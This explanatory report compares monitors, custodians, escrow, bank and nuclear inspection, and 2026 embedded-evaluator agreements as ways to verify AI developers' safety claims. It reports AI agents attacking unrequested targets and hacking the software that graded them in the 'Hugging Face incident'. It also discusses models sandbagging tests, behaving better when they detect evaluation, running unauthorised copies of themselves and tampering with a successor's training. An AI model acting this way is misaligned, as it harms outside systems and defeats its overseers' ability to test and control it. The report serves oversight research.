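# Third-party custodians and monitors as a way to verify what AI developers do

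## What custodians and monitors do, and what there is to verify at an AI developer

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard the model against theft, or to pause further training until outsiders have examined what it has built so far. Users can check hardly any of this from the finished product. They can see how a chatbot answers their questions, but not when the company ran its tests or which employees can copy the underlying files.

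One proposed way to verify what AI developers do is to bring in a third party as a monitor or custodian. A monitor has continuing access to a company and checks and reports on whether it meets its stated obligations. A custodian holds an asset, such as code, data or keys, and releases or uses it only under agreed conditions. Governments and commercial customers have long relied on both in other industries. The practice is new in AI, where developers only began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026.

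Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, which they expect to reveal less over time. A company may keep its most dangerous systems for its own use, or withhold details that would help criminals get round its safeguards. More capable models may also perform below their real ability during a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model could do without them, and that usage limits can keep testers from collecting enough results to draw statistically meaningful conclusions.

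### Holding, watching and deciding

Three jobs are easily confused: holding an asset, monitoring conduct, and deciding what follows from a breach. A custodian has to keep the asset safe and follow the release conditions, but doesn't need to judge how well the company behaves. A monitor needs more than a custodian does, including access, expertise, and enough time on the premises to notice changes. Deciding what follows from a breach requires legal or contractual authority, which custodians and monitors do not normally have.

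US Justice Department guidance separates monitoring a company from judging its compliance. In *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, Morford (2008), then acting Deputy Attorney General, defined a monitor as an independent third party who is not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The monitor can recommend changes but cannot order them. If the company rejects a recommendation, either the monitor or the company should report this and the company's reasons to prosecutors, who then judge whether the company has met its obligations. Monitoring therefore achieves little unless the monitor can see more than the company chooses to show and someone acts on the report.

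Many of the outsiders now working in AI are testers who measure what a model can do, which Brundage and colleagues call evaluation. They reserve the word verification for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the amount of computation it used in training. An evaluator can thoroughly study a model's skill at cyberattacks without learning whether the company kept any of its promises about that skill.

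### Three older institutions

Mitigation agreements come from the review of foreign takeovers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, can clear a risky investment on condition that the companies accept binding limits, for example on who may see sensitive data. Some agreements require the company to hire a third-party monitor. The company nominates and pays the monitor, but the agencies can reject the nominee, and the monitor reports to them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, read 19 agreements for *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). Eight required an outside monitor or auditor, though the sample was too small to generalise from. GAO distinguishes auditors, who look back over a defined period, from monitors, who work with the company continuously. One agreement required a company to replace certain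 software and hire a monitor to inspect the work on site as it progressed.

The agencies rely on such people partly because they cannot oversee every company themselves. At the end of 2025 they were monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and they made 40 site visits that year, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Three consultants at Ankura, a firm that sells monitoring, describe the daily work in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (Cook, Levesque and Shahid, 2021). In their account, the monitor turns each obligation into specific controls, tests each control on a schedule that may run from weekly to yearly, and investigates possible breaches. The monitor represents the agencies' expectations inside the company, but also coaches its managers and sometimes argues the company's case to the agencies, and so has loyalties to both sides.

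Monitorships arise from settlements with prosecutors or regulators. In a deferred prosecution agreement, US prosecutors typically file charges against a company but put off pursuing them while it meets set conditions, which may include accepting a monitor. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how the Justice Department's Criminal Division selects monitors. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one, a standing committee reviews the choice, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. The company pays the monitor, but hourly rates are capped and the division must approve cost estimates. The monitor's reports may go to both the company and the government. Bloom, in *Building Trust from Day One*, calls this model unique because the government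 appoints and oversees someone whom the company pays, although the CFIUS arrangement is similar. Morford wanted monitors to reduce the risk that the misconduct would recur, and ruled out using them to investigate the past or to punish.

Software escrow protects a private customer that depends on a vendor's program and might have nobody to maintain it if the vendor failed. The customer, the vendor and a neutral agent sign a contract under which the agent keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if certain events occur. According to *Software Escrow Agreement*, a description by the escrow agent Escode, the three parties agree on how the vendor makes deposits, which events trigger a release, and what the customer may then do with the code. Escode's *Release Conditions Management* gives examples of these events, including insolvency, failure to provide support, and breach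 of contract. The parties settle the fee themselves, and no government agency receives a report.

Escrow agents learned early that a deposit can be worthless. Escrow London's model contract, the *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, requires the vendor to hand over a complete copy within 20 business days and another after each new release. The law firm Lewis Silkin warns in *Software Escrow* that it can be hard to establish whether the copy is complete and current. The parties may also quarrel over whether a release event has occurred. To check deposits, agents sell tests of increasing depth, which the law firm Traverse Legal describes in *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity*. In the simplest test, the agent compares the files with an inventory. In the next, the agent builds the program from the source code. The most thorough test confirms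 that the program then works as it should.

Escrow protects a customer against losing access to code, but the vendor keeps its own copy and continues to use it. Escrow therefore doesn't address most worries about an AI developer, which concern what the company itself will do with its model or who else might obtain it.

### What an AI developer has that outsiders might check

A modern AI model consists of a fairly compact program, which sets the order of the arithmetic, and an enormous set of numbers called the model weights, which determine the output. The weights are stored as a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has the weights and the right software can run the model, so the weights are what a thief would most want.

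The weights start out as more or less random numbers. In training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. One such process is called a training run, and for the largest models it takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of the run, so that they don't have to start over when a machine breaks down. A checkpoint is also a working model that people can test or use, and engineers can resume training from it later, on other machines, perhaps in several directions at once. What a company calls "the model" may therefore be many related files.

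Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, for instance to write software or help with research. This can begin long before the company releases the model to the public, if it ever does. A promise that covers only released products does not apply to a model that the company is using but has not released.

The claims that an outsider might want to verify fall into five groups.

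| Claim | What the public product reveals | Where better evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is in use | A product name, behind which the company can change the weights | A comparison of the weights on the serving machines with the checkpoint that testers examined |
| How the company trained it | Very little beyond the company's own statement | Training code, data records, logs of chip use |
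| Whether a promised safety test came first | The dates that the company publishes | Dated test records, the identity of the checkpoint under test, the internal approval to proceed |
| Who can copy the weights | Nothing | Access lists, transfer logs, attempts by hired testers to break in |
| How staff use the model before release | Nothing | Usage records, interviews with staff |

Some of these claims are harder to verify than others. Good records may settle whether a test took place on a certain date, because the test is a single past event. Proving that nobody has copied the weights is harder, since it means ruling out copying everywhere, and logs can't fully do that. Claims about current use also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, which is a reason to want ongoing monitoring.

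*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, studies agreements between states, where one side (the "Prover") tries to show that it is complying and the other (the "Verifier") weighs the evidence. They conclude that it is very hard to show from outside which rules a computation followed. They prefer to focus on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects on which a verifier can place controls. A company and its monitor are in a similar position to the Prover and Verifier, except that the monitor may be able to enter the company's building.

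### A fictional developer and its promise

Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces that it will not train its next model beyond 10^27 arithmetic operations until an outside laboratory has finished assessing the model for dangerous abilities. Larkfield has 100,000 chips, and each sustains 10^15 operations per second during training. Together they perform 10^20 operations per second, so they reach the limit after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Larkfield is then supposed to stop training, save a checkpoint, give the laboratory access to it, and wait for the assessment to finish.

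A custodian could take a copy of that checkpoint, record when it arrived, and publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that later shows whether anyone has changed the file. If the laboratory computes the same fingerprint from the file it tested, it tested the same weights the custodian holds. But the custodian could not see whether Larkfield kept a second copy and went on training it. To prevent that, the custodian would need to control something Larkfield needs to continue, such as part of a key that unlocks every remaining copy. Somebody would still have to establish that no other copies exist.

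A monitor with access to the computing cluster's records could see whether the run stopped on day 116 and what the chips did next. If the whole cluster has worked at its full rate for 150 days, it has performed about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and Larkfield has to account for the 0.3 × 10^27 above the limit. There may be an innocent explanation, since companies run many experiments at once. The monitor could ask to see those experiments and talk to the engineers. Chips that Larkfield rents elsewhere under another name would be harder to spot. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over several distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

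A regulator would see less of the daily work and would rely mostly on reports unless it sent its own inspectors. If it had the legal power, it could demand records from cloud providers and chip sellers and check Larkfield's account against them. It could also rule on ambiguities in the promise, such as whether failed starts count towards the limit, whether a new run that begins from an old checkpoint must count the old run's operations, and whether the laboratory has "finished" when it sends its report or only when the results are reassuring. CFIUS may impose a measure only if it expects to be able to verify compliance and monitor it effectively, and the wording of Larkfield's promise would need to change to pass that test. If the promise is purely voluntary, there may be no regulator with standing to act on it, and the monitor's report would go to the board or to the public.

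### Where the views part

People who agree that Larkfield needs outside checks can still disagree about whether a monitor would have a lasting effect and whether it would be independent. A company may behave well while the monitor is there and slip back afterwards, and only evidence from past monitorships can show how often that happens. Independence is in question because Larkfield would probably nominate and pay its own monitor, as companies do under both US arrangements. Galeotti requires the company to certify that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends, presumably because the prospect of a later job could soften the monitor's report.

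The outsider also needs to know that what it inspects is authentic. The laboratory tests the file it receives, and Larkfield could be training or serving a different one. Even an honest inspection can find only what its access allows. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a model, and often cannot look at its internals. Developers answer that deeper access costs money, takes staff time and puts trade secrets at risk. Galeotti similarly complains that monitors in general can be expensive and get in the way of lawful business.

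Enforcement is the hardest part to judge from outside. CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches of mitigation agreements and conditions bring no penalty. That might reflect sensible leniency towards small lapses that companies quickly fix, or it might mean that a company in Larkfield's position could train past its limit and expect little more than a warning.

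## The case for independent evaluators working inside AI companies

The best-known case for letting outsiders work inside AI companies is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two things had persuaded Amodei. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. People in the field call this the Hugging Face incident, after a targeted company that hosts AI models. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that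 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack machines across the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. A company can take the first alone, but the second requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires coordination between governments. In the first step, a company gives a team of evaluators from an outside organisation ongoing access much like an employee's. Working inside the company, they would check whether it follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In this report's terms, they would be monitors as well as testers. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, since a company has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

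On this view, publishing more would not solve the problem. Anthropic already issues hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). The company also doesn't want to publish everything relevant to safety. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of that information would help criminals, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. An independent evaluator could examine the confidential information and publish a reasoned conclusion without disclosing it. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, so Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

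### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has made the most detailed technical argument for embedding evaluators. Until recently, outside testers often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

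Part of the problem is internal deployment. Apollo worries that a model with the wrong goals could run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's machines, or tamper with the training of its successor. This harm may already have happened by the time a tester receives the final checkpoint. Much of the risk also lies outside the model. For instance, testers can't learn by questioning the model whether the company's monitoring software covers every internal use, or what staff do when it raises an alarm.

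Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave better as a result. Evaluators inside the company can partly avoid this problem by reading records of what the model did during training and ordinary work.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research turned the argument into four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues. The claims concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

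- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about it, somebody would notice.

Only the second claim can be checked with something like a conventional test. To check the others, an outsider needs access to training data, internal usage records and the company's monitoring systems.

I find it hard to fault the negative half of this argument.

 

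A tester who sees only the final checkpoint cannot know what happened in the months before it. In the Larkfield example, the laboratory that receives a checkpoint on day 116 learns almost nothing about days 1 to 115. It is less certain that evaluators working inside the company would catch what outside testers miss. Half a dozen of them might not have spotted the Hugging Face incident in time, given how much activity they would have had to search. Apollo also had an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators would help, as it was then preparing to become one.

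### The earlier practice

Charnock and colleagues provide a scale for comparing outside testers' access, based on how far they can reach into the model, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have. At the lowest level, AL1, testers send the model questions and read its answers ("black-box" access), with minimal background information. AL2 adds substantial information and a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. At AL3, testers can inspect everything the model computes while answering, retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, and draw on comprehensive information about how the company built and protected it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result. Deeper access mainly helps testers overlook fewer dangerous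 abilities.

Earlier practice was mostly near the bottom of this scale. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the scale's longest category starts above 20 working days. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat better access for some testers, who received early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. But testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Even the terms of OpenAI's sample contract were confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely explain the limits of its own work.

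METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

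### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) and have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. These may not be narrow in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers most of what a visitor would learn there. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited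 rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Each pilot has its own scope, set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and in the terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

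| Agreement | What the outsiders examine | Staff and length | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six staff, ongoing | Risk assessments, without a company veto but with redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | The four claims about subversion | Six staff, four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
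| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | A team of interpretability researchers | Some lessons, though the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

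Reinforcement learning, in the METR row, is training in which a model tries answers or actions and software rewards the ones that score well. It can also reward cheating that the scoring fails to catch, so METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed training run, and can question checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and read transcripts and monitoring records.

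In the OpenAI pilots, outsiders examine particular questions about models and safeguards. None of them has the general task Amodei proposes, which is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Goodfire's work is the furthest from monitoring, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

The pilots also fit awkwardly on the scale from Charnock and colleagues. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, which still counts as black-box access on the scale, but they have far more time and access to internal documents than AL1 requires. Goodfire has access to the model's internals, as AL3 requires, but reports chiefly to the people whose work it examines. The scale covers access for testing dangerous abilities. It doesn't cover whether an outsider may talk to staff or publish findings, both of which matter a great deal for a monitor.

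### Rules for working on site

Transluce has published the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member beforehand, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, although Transluce can bring some of its own tools. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

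Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it assesses, but the process gives it no way to appeal outside OpenAI and its foundation. In a US monitorship, by contrast, prosecutors hear about disagreements and judge them.

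The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem for the case for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo wants evaluators inside companies largely because of the risks of unreleased models. The committee will learn what Transluce found, but the public will see only the results on released models.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI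 against gossip and misunderstanding, but also lets the company keep a true but undocumented fact out of the report.

OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can request delays to publication. Its protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods, as in computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict job moves between the evaluator and the company, much like the Justice Department's limit on hiring a former monitor.

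The largest gain over the 2025 contract may be that evaluators can describe their own constraints. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. Readers of its reports should at least be able to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none, or was unable to look.

### Altman's pledge and the pilots

On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. When the pilots arrived two months later, several safety researchers said they fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). None could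 read the company's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might learn what staff are worried about. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern quietly would therefore have reason not to contact Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but it is still less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the credible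 evaluators and useful investigations, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether the pilots are a first stage or a retreat. They have not settled the details.

OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord commits them to several layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes the external part as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can do that without giving anyone an employee's access, so Mowshowitz finds it plausible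 that the pilots satisfy the Accord. The Accord is also voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". However, the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### If the findings are unwelcome

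This arrangement can work as verification only if companies keep giving evaluators access after unwelcome findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. By contrast, the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent have legal authority.

Supporters can reply that shutting evaluators out would hurt a company competitively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how this kind of pressure can work. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's pledge, made on the day of Amodei's essay, fits that account. The gap between the pledge and the pilots suggests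 that competition may do more to make companies announce access for evaluators than to improve the terms of that access.

In the one early test, METR reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, a serious finding given Amodei's fears about AI that builds AI. Anthropic allowed the report to be published with heavy redactions and broadly agreed with it. But when a committee of British MPs asked for the missing evidence, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026). The episode counts somewhat in favour of voluntary access, though the finding also supported Amodei's public argument for slowing down. A report that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model, or that contradicted its account of its own conduct,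 would be a harder test.

A company can end the arrangement by letting it expire. The Apollo and Transluce pilots last four months and six weeks, respectively, and OpenAI can decline to renew them or offer narrower terms next time. Amodei proposes relying on companies' goodwill only temporarily. The September essay called on governments to require other leading developers to match Anthropic's commitment, and the sequel lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

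## The case for government examiners and licensed private verifiers

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, US Senator Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions so far. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he argued that Congress should require them at every company rather than rely on companies to volunteer.

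People who agree with Schiff still disagree about whom the monitors should work for. Some want public officials with powers like those of a bank examiner. Others want the government to license private firms to do most of the daily checking. Neither group would accept an arrangement that a company can end whenever it likes.

### What an invited evaluator cannot do

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The daily work is similar, since bank examiners and embedded evaluators both read internal records and question staff, but their positions differ, most of all when the company wants them to stop.

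Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, have statutory power to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot narrow the scope of an examination by contract or dismiss the examiners. Federal law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them year-round. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can be imprisoned for up to five years.

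A bank can't easily cite confidentiality to refuse an examiner. If it hands over legally privileged documents, it keeps the privilege against everyone else, so it can't argue that disclosure would expose it to lawsuits. In return, the examiners' findings stay secret. Even the bank isn't allowed to publish them, so the public learns of a problem mainly when the agency issues a formal order. METR and Apollo see less than a bank examiner would, but they can publish much more of what they find.

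A bank examiner who finds a problem usually starts by telling managers to fix it. If they don't, the agency can seek an order to stop the practice, fine the bank or its executives, and bar individuals from banking. In urgent cases it can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to set the order aside.

If Larkfield's managers decline to tell outsiders why its chips stayed busy after day 116, an invited evaluator can at most report the refusal. An examiner with a bank supervisor's powers could demand the logs and question the head of training under oath, and the examiner's agency could penalise Larkfield if it still refused.

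### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has long stationed resident inspectors at each operating site, usually at least two. Its regulations require the operator to give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Altman promised a similar arrangement, which OpenAI's pilots did not deliver. A nuclear operator, however, has to accept these terms as a condition of running the plant.

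The inspectors cannot close a plant themselves. They report to the NRC, which can order an immediate shutdown. It did this at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Most shutdowns don't need an order, because each plant's licence sets technical limits and the licence holder must shut down the reactor if, for example, too much of its emergency cooling equipment is out of service.

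AI developers hold no comparable licence. Nuclear inspectors can also check a plant against detailed engineering rules that the industry has built up over decades. An examiner at an AI company would often have to judge whether a new test measures anything useful.

### A plan for AI examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adapts bank supervision to AI. It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations, a tenth of Larkfield's limit, and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One government team would test their models, and another would examine their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams examine the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch what the other misses. Tests may show that a model became dangerous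 and the company did nothing, while an examination may show that the company never ran its own tests.

The examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework, the published document that explains how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. They would also judge whether the framework is adequate by federal minimum standards. ARI would eventually let private firms help check compliance with the framework, but it would never delegate the judgment of adequacy, since that amounts to setting public policy.

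In an emergency, senior officials could halt training, internal use or public release. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each framework would have to state when the developer must stop, much like the technical limits in a nuclear licence.

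The US government can already stop a model. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even if the decision was justified, the government was improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process. Supporters of public examiners can take this as a reason to pass a proper statute, but others can take it as a reason to keep decisions about releases away from the White House.

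### Private oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. Ball notes that many legal thresholds for advanced models failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, whose extra ability came from a later stage of training that the drafters had not anticipated. Ball therefore prefers oversight of the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

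Under this proposal, the government authorises several private bodies, and a developer may choose to join one. The body checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care. A developer that passes gets a certificate that protects it from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over misuse by its customers. If a criminal used Larkfield's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could normally try to sue Larkfield for carelessness, but a certificate would protect Larkfield from that suit.

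Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. The danger is that they also compete to be lenient, because a developer might choose whichever body requires least of it. Ball's main safeguard is government supervision. Officials would periodically review each body's licence and could revoke it if the body ignored breaches. Developers would then have reason to avoid a lax body, because they could lose their own protection if it lost its licence. The protection would also not cover a developer's reckless or deceitful conduct.

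This safeguard works only if officials can recognise a lax certifier, which takes much of the expertise that Ball doubts a government regulator would have. The incentive to join also depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers liable for misuse. If they seldom would, the protection is worth little and the riskiest companies may stay out, but if they often would, the public gives up a lot in exchange for the certificate. Some harm involves no misuse at all. Nobody had asked for the attacks in the Hugging Face incident, so protection for customer misuse would presumably not have applied.

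ARI rejects the exchange altogether. In its plan, passing an examination gives a developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour in court.

### Keeping licensed verifiers strict

The bills before Congress call a licensed private verifier an independent verification organisation (IVO). Sexton thinks IVOs might work faster than an agency and could partly shield decisions from political pressure. But in the version Sexton examined, the labs pay the firms that audit them, which could turn verifiers into rubber stamps. A private firm would also have more trouble than an agency getting classified information about, say, biological weapons.

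ARI proposes bringing in private verifiers slowly. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Once officials certified that enough capable verifiers existed in a given area of risk, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for that area. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government would still conduct a share of the examinations itself, partly to judge the quality of the private ones.

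Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. There are so few developers that a low cap could exclude verifiers that do no other work. If the rules covered five developers, such a verifier would get at least 20 per cent of its income from one of them, so a 10 per cent cap would rule it out. Public examiners can also grow too close to a company, so ARI would rotate both examiners and verifiers and restrict their moves to jobs at the developers they examine.

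ARI sees no healthy market for verifiers today and designed its plan to work even if one never develops. This makes the plan safer than one that relies on licensed verifiers from the start, but the government would have to hire many more experts at the outset.

### The laws and bills as of December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. These laws rely mainly on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. No federal bill on frontier AI has become law.

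| Law or bill | Who checks the developer | What they see or test | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No outside verifier | The state receives incident reports and the company's own summaries of risks from internal use | No approval needed before release; the state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No outside verifier | The state receives incident reports | No approval needed before release; the state can seek fines |
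| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | An independent auditor from 2028, presumably hired by the developer | The developer, once a year | No approval needed before release |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | A private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department and hired by the developer | Unredacted records at any time, in the July text | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models | The federal regulator, by withholding approval |
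| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | The developer and its models, periodically | The government, if it persuades a court |

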